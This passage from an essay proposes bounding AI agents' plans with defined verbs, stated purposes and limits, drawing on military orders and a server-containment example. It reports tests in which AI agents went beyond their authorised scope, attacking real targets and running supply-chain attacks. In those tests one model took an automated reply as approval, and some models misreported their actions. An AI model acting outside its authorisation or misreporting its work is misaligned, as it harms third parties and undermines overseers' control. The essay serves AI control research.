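Every step can fail in a way that the list doesn't cover. If a burned-out truck blocks the route, the sergeant would walk round it without deliberating, but the robot has no instruction for it. Someone can add a step for trucks, and then one for mud, but nobody can write an instruction for every contingency.

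Tolk and colleagues suggest a "decision matrix" for part of this problem. It is a table that gives the next task for each combination of current task and event. For B Company in a simulation, it might contain these entries:

| Current task | Event | Next task |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the bridge | Enemy opens fire | Return fire and report |
| Approaching the bridge | Bridge destroyed | Stop and report |
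| Seizing the bridge | Last defender leaves | Search both banks |
| Seizing the bridge | Boundary reached | Stop at the boundary |

The matrix makes doctrine and rules of engagement readable by software, and people can inspect it before the operation. It only works for events that someone anticipated. The paper also notes that different systems may have different rules of engagement for the same situation, so the designers have to decide whether the sender's rules or the receiver's apply.

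Prohibitions need the same treatment as tasks. A soldier would take "do not cross phase line Alpha" as a limit on everything else in the order. For exchanges between machines, Tolk and colleagues want such limits written out as "negative tasks", because a program that receives only a list of things to do could cross the line while carrying one out. They regard avoiding a result as a different kind of objective from achieving one, and they say the distinction seems trivial to most people but has significant implications for systems. For example, a program can mark "seize the bridge" as complete, but it has to keep checking "do not cross the line" throughout the operation.

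By 2015, German researchers had adapted Schade and Hieb's grammar for teams of robots. Humans and machines could therefore at least share the verbs, even if the robots needed more of them.

How a task should be broken down also depends on its purpose. The developers of CADET, a program that expanded a brigade's outline plan into a detailed schedule, had to add intent to the program's models of tasks. If B Company is seizing the bridge so that tanks can cross, the schedule needs an engineer to inspect the supports and a unit to direct traffic. If the company is seizing it only to stop the enemy from crossing, the schedule needs neither, but it does need anti-tank weapons on the near bank. A program that worked from the verb "seize" alone would produce the same schedule for both orders.

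### Language models as readers and writers of orders

C-BML left the intent as free text because its drafters thought no machine would be able to use it. That was reasonable in 2008, but large language models can now use a statement of intent. A current model that receives the brigade's intent and a report that the bridge is down can suggest looking for a ford.

A 2022 study inferred goals and constraints from ordinary language. This division resembles the one in an order between what a unit must achieve and what it must not do. More recent systems do more of a staff's work. A 2025 system had several language-model agents write an order together, and a Korean-style planning architecture from 2026 extracts specified and implied tasks.

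Specified tasks are easier to mark than implied ones because an examiner can list them from the text. If a model adds the implied task "inspect the bridge supports" to the OAK order, an engineer would probably call it correct. If it adds "evacuate the village", one officer might call it sensible and another might say it was only the brigade's job. A score for implied tasks therefore partly measures whether the model agrees with the officers who marked it, so a fair test would also report how far those officers agreed with each other.

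A language model can also translate ordinary text into a formal language, and a parser, a program that applies the language's grammar, can then check the result. The parser would reject an order to advance that gives no route. It would accept an order that puts the deadline in the start-time field, or that uses "secure" where the original text said "hold", because both are valid expressions in the formal language.

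A worse mistake is to fill in something the commander never said. Suppose the order is "B Company secures the bridge", and the grammar requires an end time for "secure" so that a missing one will be noticed. A model trained to be helpful may supply 0800. Because that looks plausible and passes the check, nobody asks the battalion how long it wants the bridge protected.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026) avoids this by mapping commands to a fixed vocabulary and leaving a field empty if the command doesn't state it. With an order to B Company, the staff would see an empty end time and know what to ask. The start time of the original OAK order would also be blank, and somebody would have to decide whether the company should attack at once. This is slower than letting the model fill in a time, but a staff officer can answer in a few seconds.

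One way to test a model's understanding of the verbs would be to give it the same order twice, once from an Army headquarters and once from a Marine one, and ask who is supposed to capture the bridge. Asking for definitions would be less informative, because any model trained on the US Army's manual can probably reproduce the entry for "secure". Another test could use two reports, one in which a machine gun on the ridge is still firing on the bridge and one in which only artillery can reach it, and ask whether B Company has seized the bridge. By the Army's definition, it hasn't in the first case but may have in the second.

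Shattuck's experiment with four battalions could be adapted into a harder test. A researcher could give a model the battalion's order and one of Shattuck's surprise reports, then compare its decision with the one the battalion commander expected. The company commanders' 34% match rate would be a rough baseline. The researcher should also read the model's reasoning to catch decisions that match only by coincidence.

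## Whether defined verbs and a stated purpose could bound an AI agent's plan

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a company's monitoring software detects an intruder on F-12, a server that holds customer files. The security engineer on call, who is at home, has an AI agent that can change network settings, restart machines and read logs. She types "Deal with F-12", and the agent writes a plan and starts on it while she gets dressed. Her instruction allows anything from blocking one server's traffic to shutting down the whole company.

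B Company's commander would instead get an order with a defined verb, the details that go with it, and a purpose. An AI agent's plan could have the same parts.

### The proposal

Each plan step would have to meet three conditions:

1. Its verb comes from a fixed list, and the engineer and the agent work from the same definition.
2. It fills in every detail that the definition requires, such as a boundary or an end time.
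3. It gives a purpose, introduced by "in order to".

A separate program would check each step before the agent could act on it and reject any that failed a condition. Limits on the whole plan, such as "do not touch the payroll system", would be stated separately from the steps, as control measures are in a military order.

The engineer would assign the first task and its purpose, and the agent would write the steps beneath it, so much of the plan's wording would be the agent's. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that in military uses, agents built on language models create their own sub-goals and reorder them as the situation changes. Each purpose the agent writes would therefore have to refer to a task or purpose above it, as 1st Platoon's purpose at the bridge refers to 2nd Platoon. Otherwise the agent could make up a purpose to suit whatever it planned to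 do.

No published system appears to combine all these parts, so the proposal is an inference from military practice. However, engineers have built several of them.

### Parts that already exist

The closest precedent is OpenC2, a language for sending commands to firewalls and other cyber-defence equipment. The *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 2.0* (2022), a draft from the standards body OASIS, requires every command to have an action and a target. The actions are a closed list of verbs with one-line definitions. "Deny" means to prevent an event or action from completing, and "contain" means to isolate a file, process or entity so that it can't modify or access assets or processes. Users may add new kinds of target but not new verbs.

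An OpenC2 command can include a start time or a duration, but it has no field for a purpose. OASIS assumes that somebody has already detected the event, decided that the action is warranted, and checked that the sender and recipient have the authority for it. This makes sense for a firewall that only has to block an address, but an agent that has to choose between blocking the address and shutting down the server needs a stated purpose.

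OpenC2 can also leave the method to the recipient. The OASIS mailing-list message *STIX 2.0 Specification Questions* describes three verbs of this kind that Cisco had used: investigate, mitigate and remediate. Mitigating a threat means blocking it without eliminating it, while remediating it means fixing or eliminating it. The difference is much like the one between containing an enemy force and clearing it from an area.

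Another design states purposes but doesn't define verbs. *Use and Disuse* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, has the agent keep a stack of "intentions", with the broad aim at the bottom and the current sub-purpose on top. Each intention has a label (presumably any phrase), a reason and a completion condition. The condition must name concrete points at which the agent has succeeded or can no longer pursue the purpose. Reading files and running commands count only as means, so opening another file doesn't change the intention. The stack organizes the agent's memory but doesn't limit what the agent may do.

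Planning software for armies combines a verb with a purpose. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) gives the example "Secure Route 00 to enable seizure of Objective Area 00", where the purpose of one task is another task. People would carry out that plan. Battle Management Language can link tasks in the same way, but mainly for simulated units. *IntAgent* (2026) describes an agent that manages telecommunications networks. The agent checks each of its software commands before running it and asks a person to approve critical ones.

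### A sample entry: contain a compromised server

This entry is an illustration, and both the definition and the order are invented.

*To contain a computer is to leave an intruder on it unable to reach or change any of the organization's other systems. The order must state a boundary, a duration, the permitted means, who has authority, and when to report.*

| Field | The engineer's order |
|---|---|
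| **Task** | Contain server F-12 |
| **Purpose** | In order to stop customer data leaving the company while keeping evidence for investigators |
| **Resulting condition** | Test connections from F-12 to the company's other servers all fail |
| **Boundary** | F-12 and the network settings that apply only to F-12 |
| **Duration** | Until the engineer ends the task. If she hasn't done so by 0800, ask her again |
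| **Permitted means** | Change F-12's network settings, using the agent's own account |
| **Authority** | The engineer on call. Only she can approve anything outside the boundary or the permitted means |
| **Reporting** | At the start, after every change, and at once if a change fails |

Under this definition, the intruder can stay on F-12, just as a contained enemy force can move within its limits. Removing the intruder would be a separate task with its own verb.

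The definition also leaves out the internet. Adding "or send data out" would cover it, but then containing a server with no sensitive data would require the same precautions as containing this one. OpenC2's definition is unclear on this point because a stranger's computer might or might not count as one of the "assets" that the server can't access. Without the added words, the stated purpose has to cover the customer data.

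The resulting condition lets a program test whether the definition has been met. Such tests are easier to write for a network than for a battlefield. A program can test a network by attempting a connection, but it has no equivalent way to check whether a machine gun still has a clear shot at a bridge.

### Eight ways to deal with F-12

The table shows which of eight possible actions each part of the order excludes. The boundary, permitted means and authority are counted together as one part, the limits.

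| Action | Verb | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all outbound traffic from F-12 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move F-12 to an isolated network that only investigators can reach | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block F-12's traffic to the internet only | **Excluded** | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block F-12's traffic to the company's other machines only | Allowed | **Excluded** | Allowed |
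| Disconnect every server in the building | Allowed | Allowed | **Excluded** |
| Find an administrator's password in an old email and use it to block F-12 at the main router | Allowed | Allowed | **Excluded** |
| Switch off F-12 | Allowed | **Excluded** | **Excluded** |
| Wipe F-12's disk | Allowed | **Excluded** | **Excluded** |

The verb excludes one action, the purpose excludes three more, and the limits exclude another two. Only the first two actions on the list remain. On their own, the limits would exclude four actions, two of which the verb or the purpose already excludes.

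These totals depend on which actions are on the list, so they don't measure how much each part would exclude in general. The kinds of action each part excludes are more informative. The verb and the purpose exclude responses that would fail, such as one that leaves the intruder free to attack the next server, but not the two that would work and harm other people. Only a limit excludes disconnecting every server, which would stop the data leaving and preserve the evidence but also stop everyone else's work.

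Some of the answers also depend on technical knowledge. The purpose rules out switching off F-12 because that would erase the contents of the computer's memory, which investigators may need. An agent that considered only the disk would think the evidence was safe.

### A verb fixes the result but not the means

The Army's definition of "contain" doesn't specify how to do it, and neither do most of its other definitions. An infantry company's capabilities are fairly stable, so its superiors have a reasonable idea of what it might do to seize a bridge, but an AI agent's capabilities can change with the next software update.

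In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported results from a simulated company network it had built for AI agents to attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents had one objective, which was to gain control of part of the network by recovering an administrator's credentials, and they were free to choose their own method. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from OpenAI, failed every time. Two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. They designed experiments, built or repaired their own tools and worked out new techniques. A mistake in the network's router also let them skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

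The agents had permission to attack, so none of them acted out of scope. The conditions also favoured them, since AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. But all three models had the same objective, and in practice it covered many more actions for the two more capable models. A company that wrote its verb list for last year's agent could find that the same verbs now permit actions nobody had considered.

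The best reply is to state the means as well, as the Army does for "attack by fire". The F-12 order has a field for permitted means, which lists what the agent may do and excludes everything else. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this list doesn't need a new entry each time an improved model finds a new workaround.

This makes the agent less useful. If the firewall stops responding at 0215, the agent has to contact the engineer and wait while customer data is being stolen, although it could end the theft in a second by switching off the server. Whether waiting is acceptable depends on how quickly the engineer answers. She could also decide beforehand by adding a line to the order: "If the firewall fails and I don't reply within five minutes, switch off F-12."

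### A purpose can justify going further

A stated purpose can restrain B Company, for example by making it careful with artillery near the bridge. It can also lead the company somewhere it has no permission to go, such as a ford in another battalion's area. Similarly, an AI agent might reason that because its order is meant to stop customer data leaving, and some of the data is already on a stranger's computer, it should break into that computer and delete the files.

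AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests in July 2026, when agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It concluded that harm may arise when capable agents "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope", even if nobody is misusing them (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's explanation was that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took most of the actions. On 23 October, AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software.

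An objective is the result the agent should achieve, while a purpose is the reason somebody wants that result. If the agents had also known that the test was meant to measure their skill against a particular set of practice targets, attacking strangers would have been pointless as well as forbidden. Knowing this might have restrained them, or it might have made no difference, because an agent determined to reach a result can ignore a purpose as easily as a boundary.

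The safest reply is to let the purpose narrow what the verb and the limits allow, but never widen it. If the task stops making sense, the agent may use the purpose to decide to stop and to recommend something else. In B Company's place, it would report that the bridge was down and suggest the ford, while staying on its own side of the boundary.

That rule gives up much of what armies want from the commander's intent, which is for subordinates to act sensibly when they can't ask. The loss is smaller for an agent in an office, which can ask the engineer, than it would be for a robot on a battlefield or an agent on a spacecraft. The rule would also go against what customers pay for. OpenAI faced the same conflict with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones when a task became difficult, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice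 between making it more persistent and keeping it within its authorization.

### An agent can write the right verb and do something else

Every check so far applies to the plan. The agent could write "contain F-12", fill in each field correctly, and then wipe the disk.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release are the most useful evidence on this, because the testers changed the wording of the limits and watched what happened. AISI gave the model security work inside a simulation, with the safeguards that normally block attacks switched off. It then counted the runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. All the targets were outside the assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

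| Model | Runs with a complete out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then changed the instructions to limit the model explicitly to a list of local systems. The model still completed some attacks on the simulated internet. Help Net Security describes these as occasional, which suggests that the explicit limit helped somewhat, but it gives no rate, so it isn't clear how much.

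The model also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that an agent must ask for permission therefore also needs to define what counts as an answer. In the F-12 order, only the engineer can approve something outside the limits, and she should have to name the action, so "use your best judgement" would not count as approval.

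Help Net Security reports that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which is an important limitation. The true rate could be higher or lower. However, OpenAI's own tests support AISI's findings. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

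The reply to this objection is that something other than the agent has to enforce the limits. A fixed list of verbs could make that easier, because somebody could decide beforehand which permissions each verb needs:

| Verb | What a separate program lets the agent do |
|---|---|
| **Inspect** | Read logs and settings on the named machine |
| **Contain** | Change the named machine's network settings until the end time |
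| **Restore** | Replace the files on the named machine from an approved backup |

With an approved step to contain F-12, the agent could change only F-12's network settings. An attempt to wipe the disk would fail, whatever the agent had written or intended. A few people could prepare such permissions for thirty verbs in a week or two, but nobody could prepare them for every phrase an agent might use.

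This would not stop the agent from logging in with the administrator's password from the old email, so the company would need a second check at the router, such as a code sent to the administrator's phone. The engineer should get her reports from the firewall's own records as well as from the agent. Reports of checkable facts would have helped at Safwan, and they matter more when the subordinate sometimes misreports its own actions.

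The verb would still be useful when someone reviews what the agent did. If the approved step was "contain F-12" and a reviewer finds in the records that the agent changed another server, the reviewer can see the mismatch without reconstructing what the agent was thinking. If the step had been "deal with F-12", the reviewer would first have to settle what the instruction meant.

### The boundary in the order can be wrong

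An agent can also cause harm by correctly following a mistaken order. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error, Anthropic explains, left the models connected to the open internet. If a model believed the instructions, it had some reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise.

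AISI's July incident had a different cause. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, according to its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. It had also switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. In Anthropic's case, the boundary existed only in the instructions, so the obvious remedy is for someone to try reaching the internet from inside the agent's environment before the agent starts.

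A second remedy is for the order to tell the agent to stop and report if it finds evidence that the order's description of the situation is false. An officer ordered to shell a village described as empty would be expected to do the same on seeing laundry on the lines. But a model disposed to finish its task may explain the evidence away, and it could plausibly attribute the evidence to a realistic simulation.

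These failures seem to be rare among Anthropic's tests. The company searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious. Claude was checking Claude models, so an outside review would be more convincing.

### Officers share training and accountability

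A captain ordered to "secure" an objective has spent years learning the word from the same manuals as the colonel who wrote the order. Captains also know that they may have to explain their decisions to a superior or a court. A language model was probably trained on those manuals, but it does not risk a career when it makes decisions.

Researchers have asked which parts of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, set out the principles that several Western armies use, together with ratings of whether each suits a machine:

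| Principle | Suits a machine? |
|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no |
| Competence | Yes |
| Risk acceptance | Yes |

The ratings date from 2020, before current language models existed, and "yes and no" is a vague answer. Hepworth and colleagues explain that the answer depends on the machine's job and the situation. Simple tasks translate well into orders for a machine, while broader missions contain implied actions that need more context. A commander can become confident in a machine's behaviour, but the machine can't trust the commander in return.

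Hepworth and colleagues still want to replace "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises the machine and can intervene, with "meaningful human command", in which the machine acts on its own within the commander's intent. In their view, the intent bounds what a machine may do. This relies too heavily on the intent. In the F-12 example, the purpose did not exclude the borrowed password, and B Company's purpose drew it towards the neighbouring battalion. Hepworth and colleagues do expect other controls on the machine, and they warn that it is more likely to misinterpret the intent and exceed its bounds in complex situations.

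*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more explicit arrangement, an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons and vehicles. It resembles an advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments to accept if they later become unable to choose. Commanders would study the system in simulations and exercises, then agree, without time pressure, on the actions it may take and accept responsibility for them. Devitt compares the directive to a contract that investigators can examine if something goes wrong. The chapter describes the method but doesn't specify what any particular directive should contain.

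An entry such as "contain" could be one clause of a directive like that. The engineer who assigned the task would be accountable for the order, and whoever approved the verb list would be accountable for the permissions attached to each verb. The agent's lack of accountability would then still matter, but less. However, naming the engineer in the authority field may mean little if she has thirty agents working at night.

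Shared training also protects less than it appears to. In Shattuck's experiment, officers from the same battalion understood and followed their commander's intent in only 34% of the episodes. An agent has one advantage over them because a company can test it on the same surprise a thousand times before trusting it with a server. It could also give a backbrief in seconds and answer forty "what if" questions about the plan, though the answers would not prove much on their own. In a September 2026 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

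An order for a current AI model needs less explanation and more enforcement than Kott and Alberts (2017) expected. In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, they predicted that machines would stick to formally stated goals and miss people's unstated preferences, and that people would find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as specific as the machines required. People still find it difficult to be that specific, but current models can guess that an engineer who types "Deal with F-12" would like to keep her evidence. Some models have also ignored boundaries stated in plain words.

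### No list covers every action

The Army lets commanders use ordinary words when none of its listed tasks fits. An agent with the same freedom would have no real bound, since it could describe any action in ordinary words. An agent restricted to the list will eventually need a verb that the list doesn't include.

OpenC2 keeps its list closed partly by including some very broad verbs. For example, "set" means to change a value, configuration or state of a managed entity. Wiping a disk changes its state, and so does almost anything else an agent might do to a computer. A list with one verb that broad can cover everything, but the verb then rules out hardly anything.

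A command with a fixed verb also needs a place for the details. In OASIS's *question regarding construction of an openc2 command*, a user wants to quarantine a file on a particular machine. The user has chosen the verb "deny" and identified the file, but isn't sure where in the command to name the machine. The user knows this detail is missing, but an agent might leave it out and quarantine the file everywhere.

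The problem is worst for general-purpose assistants. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "execute the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about". The verb could be "pay", which should require an amount and a recipient. The user hasn't stated either, so the assistant has to find them in an email. If there are two emails to Alice about money, it has to guess or ask. Requiring both fields helps because the assistant must then show them to the user before it pays.

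The best reply is to use the list only where the work is narrow enough. Twenty or thirty verbs might cover most of what an agent should do to a compromised server at night. If a step doesn't fit any of them, the agent should stop and ask. If the instruction doesn't supply a required detail, the agent should leave the field empty, as OrbitTAMP does, and ask about it. The people who review these questions could add a verb when the same gap keeps appearing, but the agent should not be able to add one itself.

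But if the agent asks forty times a night, the engineer will start approving everything so that she can sleep. The company could set thresholds like an army's bypass criteria. The agent might block a machine without asking if fewer than ten people use it, but wake the engineer before any action that would affect ten or more.

### How to test the proposal

AISI's test suggests a way to find out whether the format would help. A researcher could build a simulated company with a compromised server and give the same model four versions of the task:

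| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| A | "Deal with F-12" |
| B | The defined verb with its required details, but no limits |
| C | Version B and the purpose |
| D | Version C and the limits |

Each run would include a surprise, such as a firewall that stops responding, a useful password in an old email, or an automated answer to a request for permission. For all four versions, the researcher would count the runs in which the agent acted outside the boundary in version D. Comparing B with C would show whether a stated purpose makes the agent less or more likely to cross that boundary. The researcher should also record how often the agent contained the server and how many questions it asked, because an agent that did nothing would never cross the boundary.

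The test would need many runs. If version A led to out-of-scope actions 29% of the time, as in AISI's first test of GPT-6 Astra, and another version halved that rate, the researcher would need about 120 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If version A's rate were 6.3%, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting a halving would take about 700 runs of each.

The limits should exist only in the agent's instructions during these runs. If a separate program also blocked forbidden actions, all four versions might look equally safe even if their wording affected what the agent tried to do.
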